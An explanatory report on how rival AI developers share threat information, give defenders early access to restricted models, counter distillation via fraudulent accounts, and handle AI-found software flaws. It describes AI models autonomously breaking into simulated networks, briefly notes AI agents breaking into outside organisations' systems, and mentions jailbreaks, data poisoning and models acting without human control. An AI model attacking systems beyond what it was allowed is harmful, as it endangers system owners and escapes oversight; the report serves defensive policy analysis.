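# Cooperation between AI developers on cybersecurity, and their joint dealings with governments

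## Why rival AI developers work together on security

Companies that compete to build the most capable AI models also cooperate on cybersecurity. They warn one another about attackers, give outside defenders access to restricted models, and address governments and the public jointly. Most of this cooperation dates from 2025 and 2026.

Developers took their first formal step in March 2025, when members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed to share information about threats. In 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders early access to a restricted model, and in August more than 100 companies signed an open letter on cyber defence. That year, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' systems, and the two companies had to decide whom to tell. Developers also made agreements with governments, including the White House Accord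 and the Paris call. In December they joined the US government in urging organisations to replace older encryption.

Four other cases go beyond cybersecurity. In one, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour the developer did not intend. The other three are proposals: an exemption from competition law for safety work, a shared standards body, and a joint slowing of development. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said in September 2026 that his company had been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). It is unclear whether rivals' habits of cooperating on cybersecurity will carry over to matters like these.

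### The organisations

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Frontier developers founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit, in 2023. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), its executive director's testimony to a US House subcommittee in June 2026, lists six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), a channel for sharing information about threats, and more than $10 million for security research and evaluations. The Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream* also aims to develop common tests of models' hacking ability and common thresholds for calling that ability dangerous. The Forum has a policy against lobbying but depends on industry support, which is relevant when weighing Meserole's testimony.

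Two government bodies test AI models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the US Department of Commerce and has voluntary channels with many developers. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a research organisation in the British government's science and technology department.

Two American security agencies also matter. The National Security Agency (NSA) collects foreign intelligence from communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps protect civilian networks and can order civilian federal agencies to fix a flaw. Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, described those orders as signals for everyone else too, in FedTech's *Federal Cyber Leaders Call for Unified, Action-Oriented Defense Against AI-Accelerated Threats* (2025). The Trump administration cut CISA's staff by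 around a third in 2025 (Crellin, *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats*, 2026).

### Flaws, patches and disclosure

CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency team, used OpenAI models to help find six vulnerabilities in RouterOS, the software on MikroTik's routers. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or a system that an attacker can use. One that the maker does not yet know about is called a zero-day, because the maker has had zero days to repair it. The Polish researchers tested their findings on real systems and coordinated disclosure with MikroTik, which released fixes, or patches. CERT Polska then confirmed that the patches stopped the attacks it had observed. This account comes from an OpenAI web page, *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. OpenAI has an interest in the story, though the steps it describes are routine.

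Coordinated disclosure means telling those who can fix a flaw before telling the public. A public announcement also informs attackers, and the owner of a vulnerable router can do little with that information without a patch. Releasing a patch carries a risk too, because attackers can compare the old and new software, work out what changed, and target devices that have not yet been updated.

### What changed in 2026

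Breaking into a company network used to take scarce human skill, because an attacker has to find several weaknesses and chain them together over hours or days. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated attack of this kind called The Last Ones. It has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and the institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

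AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. A second company had thus matched the April result within weeks, which suggests that one developer's caution with one model gains little time. A guest commentary for RUSI, a London defence think tank, similarly argued that the ability belongs to a class of models, not just Mythos, and will probably spread, including to China, where the company 360 Digital Security Group has reported progress with its own system.

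However, the simulated network was an easy target, because nobody was defending it and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access to the network.

Observers disagree about how sudden the change was. Meserole told Congress that the new models were on trend. In early 2025, researchers had forecast that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, would reach 87% in early 2026. When that time came, the leading models scored about 80%, and Mythos scored 93%. But the maximum score is 100%, which leaves little room for a jump. UK AISI measures how long a cyber task (in human working time) a model can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7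 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin. But only six of the tasks take a human eight hours or more, so the measure is weaker for the long tasks needed to test the newest models' limits. AISI says it is unclear whether a new, faster trend has begun.

On 22 June 2026, the heads of six cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, issued a joint warning. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) predicts that frontier models will exceed the industry's expectations and adds, "The timeline is not years, it is months." The agencies urged organisations to patch faster, take systems off the internet where they can, isolate or replace old ones, and rehearse for break-ins. They conceded that none of this advice was new. CyberScoop pointed out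 that the statement does not specifically cite secret sources for its forecast. Outsiders therefore can't check the forecast, and the main evidence the statement offers is that six agency heads were willing to sign it.

OpenAI was more specific about its own model. Its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, has a High level and above it a Critical one. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

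- With no human stepping in, it can find zero-days of every severity and build working attacks on them, in many well-protected critical systems in the real world.
- Given only a broad goal, it can devise a new strategy for attacking a well-protected target and carry it out from start to finish.

A High rating requires safeguards before release, and a Critical rating requires them during development too, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August 2026 that the company could not rule out the Critical level for a coming model, Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first, on 1 September. In expert-led tests, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser and ran commands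 on the computer. It had also gone from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system.

Two days later, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra and limited access to its most advanced cyber abilities (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). OpenAI itself had written the definition, run the assessment and decided that its safeguards were good enough.

A government test in December partly supported the rating. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder simulated network, with stronger controls and no deliberately planted route in. The models were told to take control of the research division's Windows systems, but not how to do it, which is close to OpenAI's second condition. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in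 all 11 that ran to the end, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

The last two figures come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), which also describes the test's limitations. The testers had disabled the models' safeguards. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. It ran automated protection on its machines but had no security staff, human or AI, who might have noticed and responded to an intrusion over fifteen hours. An error in the router's setup weakens the headline result most. It let the models pass off their connections as internal ones, so they never had to break through the outer layer. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But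 in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* he also notes that many live company networks may be less secure than the simulated one.

### Why rivals cooperate, and why they hold back

AI developers face the same attackers. Meserole told Congress that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea have used advanced AI agents in their operations, from scouting a target to stealing its data. A group that loses its account with one developer can open one with another, and each developer sees only the part of a campaign that involves its own service. The same is true of adversarial distillation, which is training a model on outputs obtained from another company's model in violation of that company's terms. In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA issued a joint advisory about China-based companies doing this to American developers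 on an industrial scale.

Sharing a warning also takes little effort. CERT Polska did its work on RouterOS once, and every owner of an affected router could install the resulting fix. Describing a new method of attack to five competitors is little more work for a developer than describing it to one.

Rival developers also rely on much of the same software. While OpenAI was testing Astra on flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser, the model found and used two zero-days, and OpenAI began reporting them to the maintainers. Leaving them unreported would also have put OpenAI's own users at risk, since many people reach ChatGPT through browsers built on the same engine.

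Governments can provide foreign intelligence that no company has. An intelligence agency may learn of a hostile group's plans abroad before the group touches any developer's servers. Outsiders can't easily judge how much of this intelligence reaches the companies, because public advisories contain only part of what is shared. Information also flows from companies to governments. In December 2026 the NSA based a warning about encryption on discoveries that leading AI companies had disclosed, according to La Nación's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*.

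Trade secrets, rivalry and the law make this cooperation harder. A useful warning needs detail, such as which request got past which safeguard and how the company noticed, but competitors can learn from the same detail how the safeguard works. Rivals' sales teams can also use a company's admission of an incident against it. Firms have little reason to state these commercial motives in public, so the legal obstacles are better documented. Meserole asked for clear guidance on what competitors may tell each other under antitrust and export control law, and on when the government might have to publish what a company has told it in confidence.

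Companies also worry about liability. In autumn 2025 the US National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, called for a long-term renewal of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which gives legal protection to companies that share threat data. FedTech reports that he thought seeing the government act on the data they had sent would persuade companies more than legal protection would.

### Four degrees of cooperation

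How much a developer gives up by cooperating depends heavily on what it agrees to do. Cooperation can be divided into four degrees, ordered from least to most given up.

1. **Sharing information.** A developer tells others about an attacker, a method of attack, a vulnerability or an incident of its own. Its models and its plans stay as they were. The FMF agreement of 2025 is of this kind.
2. **Sharing access.** A developer lets outsiders use or examine a model that is not open to everyone. The outsiders may be defenders, as in Project Glasswing, or government testers, or a competitor. They learn things about the product that its maker can't take back.
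3. **Accepting common rules.** Several developers bind themselves to the same requirement, for instance a test that every model must pass before release, so that one of them can be in breach. OpenAI's Critical rating falls short of this, since OpenAI alone defined and applied it. A small move in this direction is the common scale for rating jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards) that OpenAI says it is working out with industry partners.
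4. **Accepting common limits on development.** Developers agree to hold back how fast they build more capable models, so that safety work can keep up; the usual word is pacing. When OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, it acted alone, so that pause does not count. A joint limit is harder to reach than a joint warning, because a company that keeps to it loses ground to any rival that does not.

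## Sharing threat information through the Frontier Model Forum

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that all its member firms had signed an agreement to share information about dangers specific to the most advanced AI. Building a channel for this had been part of the Forum's job since its launch in July 2023. It then spent about a year working out with the firms' experts and lawyers what rivals could tell one another. The agreement is voluntary, and so far only the Forum's six members take part.

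The announcement, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, sets out three kinds of information that members may share:

- Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in the models or their safeguards. Jailbreaks belong here, and so does data poisoning, where someone plants harmful examples in the material that a model learns from.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. A firm might report who the attackers are, how they get in, or what technical traces they leave.
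- Capabilities of concern are things a model can do that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, or acting without human control.

Capabilities of concern are probably the hardest of these to share, because a firm that tells its competitors about a new one also reveals how far its own research has got.

### How a report travels

If a researcher at one member firm finds a prompt that defeats the safeguards on several companies' models, the firm can keep the finding to itself because the agreement is voluntary. If the firm decides to share it, the finding must fit one of the three categories. The firm then sends it through a confidential system that the Forum built, under legal terms meant to protect trade secrets and comply with antitrust law. At the other firms, it should reach the teams who build defences against that sort of attack.

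Those teams may use it only for certain purposes. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a May 2026 brief, lists nine, including detecting threats, testing models, improving safeguards and repairing the firm's own systems. A firm may generate training data from a report if the aim is to close a known safety gap in its model, but making the model more capable is not a listed purpose. Some purposes are broad ("safety research" could cover a good deal), and the Forum doesn't explain who checks that members keep to them.

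In its announcement and later updates, the Forum also doesn't say whether a report goes to all five other firms or only some of them, how fast it gets there, or whether the sender can stay anonymous. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, assessed the companies' incident reporting in *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) and noted that details of how the agreement works and how firms use it were unclear. The list of permitted uses has since clarified some of those details.

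### What the members have shared

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members had exchanged the agreed kinds of information, and gives as examples security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It gives no example of a capability of concern. The Forum had also used the channel to write guidance on dual-use prompts, requests that could come from a legitimate researcher or from someone planning harm. The guidance covers biology and cybersecurity and comes with datasets for testing models.

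The update gives no figures for reports sent or attacks prevented. In its May brief, the Frontier Model Forum said that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member firms, but it didn't describe any. Some secrecy is unavoidable, because publicly describing a working jailbreak would spread it. But a yearly count of reports would be of little use to attackers, and without one nobody outside the six firms can tell how much the channel is used.

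Most of the May brief is about keeping information sharing separate from incident reporting and incident response. Incident reporting means formally notifying a government authority after something has gone wrong, usually because the law requires it. Incident response means containing the damage and recovering from it. The Forum warns against rules under which sharing a finding with other firms would automatically create a duty to report it to a regulator. It argues that firms would then share less, and that near misses in particular would stay hidden.

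That is plausible, since a company has little reason to volunteer a near miss if it could be investigated as a result. The drawback of the separation is that six companies may know about a serious weakness while the authorities don't. At a workshop held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in May 2026, the Forum's slides stated that it is not involved in mandatory incident reporting. It was still exploring what it might share with governments voluntarily.

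### How labs copy a rival's model

Adversarial distillation is the threat with the fullest public record. In distillation, a developer has a strong "teacher" model answer many questions and trains a weaker "student" model on the answers. The student acquires some of the teacher's skill at a fraction of the cost. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is over labs that distill a competitor's model without permission.

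Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so a Chinese lab that wants to copy it first has to find another way to get access. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), labs usually buy access from proxy services, which run large networks of fraudulent accounts and replace accounts that Anthropic bans. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers.

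The lab then sends prompts in bulk. A single request for a careful data analysis looks ordinary, but tens of thousands of variations on it stand out when they come from hundreds of coordinated accounts and all target one narrow skill. Accounts that Anthropic traced to the Chinese lab DeepSeek asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might lie behind a finished response, which is valuable for training a model to reason. They also had Claude grade answers against a scoring guide, so that the grades could guide the training of another model.

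Anthropic published these findings in February 2026. It had counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and attributed them to three labs: over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, and over 150,000, or roughly 1% of the total, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

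Anthropic based its attributions on internet addresses, the data attached to each request and the infrastructure that the accounts used. In some cases, other companies that had seen the same actors on their own platforms confirmed the finding. So Anthropic was already exchanging information with rivals or other partners by February, and it said it was passing technical indicators to other AI labs, cloud providers and authorities.

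### The joint response

On 6 April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share information that would help them detect distillation. The story, published by Bloomberg Law as *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. A longer version in the Hindustan Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, adds that OpenAI confirmed its part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. Two days later the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, welcomed the arrangement as a strong first step. Its article *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026) describes the arrangement as an announcement by the three firms, which overstates how much they had said in public.

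Pooling data makes sense because the Chinese labs spread their requests across providers. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the joint advisory of September, describes Chinese companies deliberately dividing their work this way so that no single provider can detect the whole. When one route closes, their software automatically switches to another. If Anthropic banned a network of accounts and shared its payment methods, internet addresses and timing patterns, OpenAI could search its own traffic for the same traces before the network had done much copying there.

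The campaigns nevertheless continued. In a later report, Anthropic accused at least seven Chinese labs of running them. According to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), it attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone between May and July 2026, over nine times the February total for three labs combined. DeepSeek's total had also grown, to more than 12.1 million exchanges in fourteen days of July. Anthropic may have become better at spotting the traffic, so we can't tell from these figures whether sharing information reduced it. But labs clearly still had plenty of access to Claude three months after the April report.

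Moonshot also secretly forwarded some of its customers' questions to Claude and presented Claude's answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. According to Infobae, it sent close to 300,000 questions in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts.

By October, Anthropic said early evidence suggested that new safeguards had cut the amount of data distillers collected by around 90% to 99%. It credited its own classifiers, which are programs that recognise suspicious requests, and not information from other firms. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* also relays a report by The Information, based on unnamed sources, that DeepSeek and Moonshot had responded by turning to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, where defences were looser. If that is right, Anthropic's better defences moved the problem to OpenAI, a fellow Forum member, and whatever the two had shared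 was not enough to prevent it. OpenAI had not confirmed the claim about Astra, but on 30 September it had announced that it had disrupted a campaign involving more than 15,000 users, and it attributed a core group of them to people linked to Moonshot.

Shared account data also can't catch everything, because a lab can get a model's outputs without having an account of its own. Martindale (2026) points out in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that labs can buy conversations that third parties have had with American models.

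### What the accused say

Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation, IBTimes UK notes, and neither it nor DeepSeek has confirmed the claims about Astra. A US official told Reuters that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique when US Commerce Department officials raised it at meetings in Chengdu in July 2026. According to the same official, the Chinese side said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. The Straits Times published the Reuters investigation in November as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

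The Chinese officials have a point about distillation, which is not illegal and is also used by developers elsewhere. The American firms mainly allege that the labs used false accounts to break the firms' terms of service. Nobody independent has published server logs or account records that would prove the specific campaigns took place. But the three US agencies backed the accusation in September, naming six Chinese companies and adding that the Chinese government was probably aware.

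Reuters found separate evidence that Chinese firms and universities commonly use output from American models to train domestic ones. Its reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. These documents don't show who ran the accounts that Anthropic banned.

### Public safety or revenue

US officials have estimated that distillation costs the American firms billions of dollars in annual profit, according to an unnamed person cited in the Hindustan Times version of the Bloomberg story. Most Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them, and they are often cheaper to use. City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* presented the April arrangement as an effort by the companies to protect their commercial edge.

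The firms argue that copying is also dangerous. Training on a model's answers transfers its skills without its safeguards. Many safeguards are outside the model, such as filters that check each request and staff who ban abusive accounts, and a copy can't learn those from answers. Meserole told Congress in June that this creates two threats to American infrastructure: state-linked hackers could use the copied skills against the United States, and if a lab releases its copy openly, any criminal can use it without safeguards.

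This argument depends on whether the copying lab adds safeguards of its own. Anthropic wrote in February that copied models were "unlikely to retain" the original protections, but it didn't report testing any. *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) mentions in its footnotes that attackers have used DeepSeek's models, but it also cites reports by Google and Anthropic on attackers' use of AI more broadly, so misuse isn't limited to copies. Reuters notes that distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities, and it is unclear whether the most harmful skills are among those that carry over.

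The targets that Anthropic listed in February show that the labs mostly tried to take skills that customers pay for, such as coding, data analysis and the use of software tools, though coding ability also helps with hacking. A case in the later report fits the safety argument better. The Chinese lab Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, first targeted the cyber abilities of Fable, Anthropic's most advanced model. According to Infobae, it gave up when the defences proved too difficult and turned to the older Opus 4.6.

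Motive also matters for the agreement itself, because the Forum describes the arrangement as a way to manage risks to national security and public safety, and limits what firms may do with the information accordingly. Using false accounts to reach a model fits the agreement's definition of a threat, but the three companies also need distillation itself to count as a security problem, since a pact between competitors to protect their prices would be much harder to defend in law. Meserole asked the government for clearer guidance on distillation in particular.

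Distillation is thus a poor test of whether these firms will cooperate for the public's sake. Safety and revenue both favour sharing, so companies that cared only about revenue would probably do the same. Jailbreaks are a better test, because a firm that helps competitors repair their safeguards gains no sales and may give up a small advantage. The Forum says its members do share jailbreaks, and they agreed to do so a year before the distillation effort became public, but outsiders have no way to measure this sharing.

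### Developers outside the Forum

Some important developers are not members of the Forum, including xAI, Nvidia, the start-up Reflection and all the Chinese labs. Nvidia and Reflection both offer open models, and the September advisory names xAI's Grok among the models that Chinese companies copied. A network that Anthropic and OpenAI have both blocked can then try xAI, which would not have received a warning through the Forum. In February 2026 the Forum said it intended to test sharing information with other frontier developers, and in May it still described this as work in progress.

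Older industries share threat information through broader bodies called information sharing and analysis centres, or ISACs, each of which serves a whole sector, such as banking, health care or electricity. Members send the ISAC details of attacks, its analysts check and combine them, and it warns the other members, often without naming the victim. Small firms can usually join as well as large ones. The Forum's channel works on the same principle but has only six members, all of them large. It also covers dangerous abilities in the members' own products, which a banking ISAC has no need to do.

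The US government has planned an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) for AI since 2025. President Trump's AI Action Plan gave the task to the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In February 2026, Nick Andersen of CISA called the project an "ongoing policy dialogue" and said he did not know when it would be finished, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

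In June Meserole advised Congress to strengthen existing channels, which he thought would be faster and more effective than building new institutions. He also wanted channels to carry a few useful warnings rather than large amounts of technical data. Both points are reasonable, but his organisation runs one of those channels and would gain influence if Congress agreed. A new centre could admit the developers that the Forum leaves out.

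The Straits Times' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says* reported that in July 2026 the government announced a group through which AI developers and providers of essential services can share the software flaws that AI finds. A clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, created under the executive order that led to the group, collects reports of these flaws in software of all kinds, checks them, removes duplicates and helps to get patches out. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* names the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War as its managers. Gold Eagle does not cover attacks on AI systems themselves, which an AI-ISAC would handle, so a warning about a new jailbreak or a network of fraudulent accounts would still need another route.

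It is also uncertain which agency would lead. Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, describes a report whose proposals would make CISA responsible for protecting AI models and data centres and open a range of federal services to the industry. But CISA was not part of the AI task force that the White House presented that autumn. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, cites experts who feared that the group could struggle to work with critical infrastructure operators without CISA.

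## Early access for defenders: Project Glasswing and the August 2026 open letter

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release the model to the public because it was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead, it started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to the model so that they could repair their systems before attackers had anything comparable. Two of the first partners, Google and Microsoft, compete with Anthropic in AI.

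A developer reveals more to competitors by giving them access to a model than by sending them a warning, but Anthropic could hardly leave out Google and Microsoft. Only Google can fix Chrome and only Microsoft can fix Windows, so a list of flaws in either product does the public little good until the product's owner receives it.

### The terms of access

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch announcement of 7 April, names eleven partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, which they could use to scan their own code and open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain.

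Anthropic promised the participants up to $100 million in credits for free use of the model. After the preview period, they would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) they fed into the model and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic also donated $4 million in cash, with $2.5 million going through the Linux Foundation to two open-source security efforts, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation.

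The duties to share lessons were loose. Partners would exchange information and good practice "to the extent they're able", and Anthropic would report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned and any fixes it could disclose. The partners' agreements also contained confidentiality terms, which Anthropic said the partners had asked for. Anthropic relaxed these terms in May, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*, so that partners could pass findings to affected companies, governments, the press and the public. Without that change, a partner that found a flaw in another company's product might have had to go through Anthropic to warn that company.

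The US government played a small part in the launch. Anthropic briefed senior officials beforehand, including people at CISA and CAISI, and offered to help the government evaluate the model. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reported that it was unclear whether the government had accepted. Anthropic and the government were in court at the time because the government had tried to declare the company a supply chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models.

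Platformer, whose author's fiancé works at Anthropic, asked outside experts whether the company was exaggerating. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, called the project "a big deal, and really necessary". He expected open-weight models to match the leading ones at finding bugs within about six months, after which any ransomware gang could do so cheaply. By his estimate, the partners had little time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 caught up even sooner on UK AISI's simulated network.

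### One flaw from discovery to patch

On 26 March, before the project's launch, Claude found a critical flaw in wolfSSL, an open-source library that programs use to encrypt their connections. Anthropic says billions of devices rely on it. When a device connects to a bank's website, wolfSSL checks the site's certificate, a digital proof of identity. The flaw let an attacker forge certificates, so a fake site could pass as the real one.

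According to Anthropic's record of the case, *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl*, its security team checked the finding and sent it to wolfSSL's maintainers on the day of discovery. The maintainers acknowledged it the same day and released a patch thirteen days later, on 8 April. Anthropic published the technical details on 2 June, almost eight weeks after the patch, which gave users time to install it. Its usual policy is to publish 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one arrives sooner.

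For each report, Anthropic also publishes a hash, a string of characters computed from the text. The hash doesn't reveal anything about the flaw. Once Anthropic releases the full report, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company hasn't changed the report since publishing the hash.

This case went unusually smoothly. Claude can produce candidate flaws far faster than people can verify, report and fix them. Most findings have to pass through one of six outside security firms that Anthropic hired. The firm reproduces the problem, judges how serious it is and, if the flaw is real, writes a report for the maintainers. Somebody then has to check whether a fix already exists. The maintainers must design, test and release a patch, and even then a device stays vulnerable until its owner or manufacturer installs the new version.

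### Where the work piles up

Anthropic published its first results on 22 May, in an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model.

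The figure of ten thousand comes from Anthropic. The update does not include how many of those flaws had been independently verified or how many the partners had fixed. Partners have good reason not to disclose unfixed flaws in their products, but this means nobody outside the project can check its best-known figure.

Anthropic had scanned over 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos Preview, which flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical in severity. People had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed that 1,587 (90.6%) were real flaws but judged only 1,094 (62.4%) to be high or critical, so the model often overrated severity.

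Anthropic had by then reported an estimated 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. It explained the gap by saying that many reports were less than 90 days old, that some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and that maintainers were already overloaded. Some had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

Anthropic's public dashboard tracks flaws of every severity in open-source projects. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), posted to a security mailing list in May, reproduces the dashboard's first figures. Anthropic (2026) last updated the dashboard on 2 November. All the numbers below are Anthropic's own.

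| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 6% of the reported flaws by May and about 12% by November. The backlog of reported, unpatched flaws still grew from about 1,500 to about 4,450 between those dates, because Anthropic sent out roughly six and a half new reports for every additional patch.

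That backlog may include false alarms, which will never get a patch. Anthropic warns that there may be some among the 3,225 of the 5,087 reports it sent straight to maintainers without any outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. The backlog also leaves out confirmed flaws that Anthropic hasn't yet reported, because neither it nor the outside firms have had time to.

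Anthropic wrote in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That average can include only patched flaws, so it leaves out the slow cases, which are now the large majority.

Patching goes faster when the organisation that finds a flaw also owns the code. Anthropic reported in May that business customers of Claude Security, its commercial scanning tool, had used a publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. They were fixing their own software, so they didn't have to wait for a volunteer. This suggests that Glasswing helps organisations with their own engineers most, and the small open-source projects whose code they use least.

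The backlog also adds to a worry that the journalist Kelsey Piper raised in April, when she pointed out that a private company now had powerful ways to attack almost every well-known piece of software. A thief who broke into Anthropic could steal both the model and the details of thousands of unfixed flaws, which become more valuable the longer patches take.

### The dispute over the November figures

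The harshest assessment of the project came from Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities. His *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixed flaws and calls the result "a staggering failure". Garrity counted the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings. Anthropic's dashboard, which covers every patch the company knows of, gave 629 on the same date. VulnCheck's own tracking also found more than the ledger showed, attributing 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all those published worldwide in 2026. Even by Anthropic's higher count, maintainers had patched only one in eight of the flaws reported to them.

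Garrity also noted that attackers were known to have used only two of the 442 flaws, and took this as evidence that Anthropic had overstated the danger. This is weak evidence, because the project was meant to get flaws repaired before attackers found them. We would expect a low number if it had succeeded, but also if the flaws had never been of much use to attackers.

Between September and November, the number of ledger entries marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own findings. By that definition, Claude had reported the same bugs twice and Anthropic had been slow to notice the repeats. Garrity instead read the rise as confirming his warning that if findings sat unreported for too long, other people would find and fix the same bugs first. The company says it stopped counting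 these duplicates, which is why some of its November totals were lower than October's.

He makes a stronger case about the share of findings that Anthropic counts as correct, which rose from 90.8% at the dashboard's launch to 94.2% in November. The figure comes from the outside firms that Anthropic hired, and includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. Anthropic acknowledges the weakness and recommends the number of patches as a more reliable, though slow, measure.

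### Sending the reports unchecked

By October Anthropic had concluded that people couldn't check the model's findings fast enough. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that on 8 October the company had more than 29,000 candidate flaws and had manually reviewed about 6,000. That day it launched OSS Scanner, a service for open-source projects. Maintainers request a scan and sort through the model's findings themselves.

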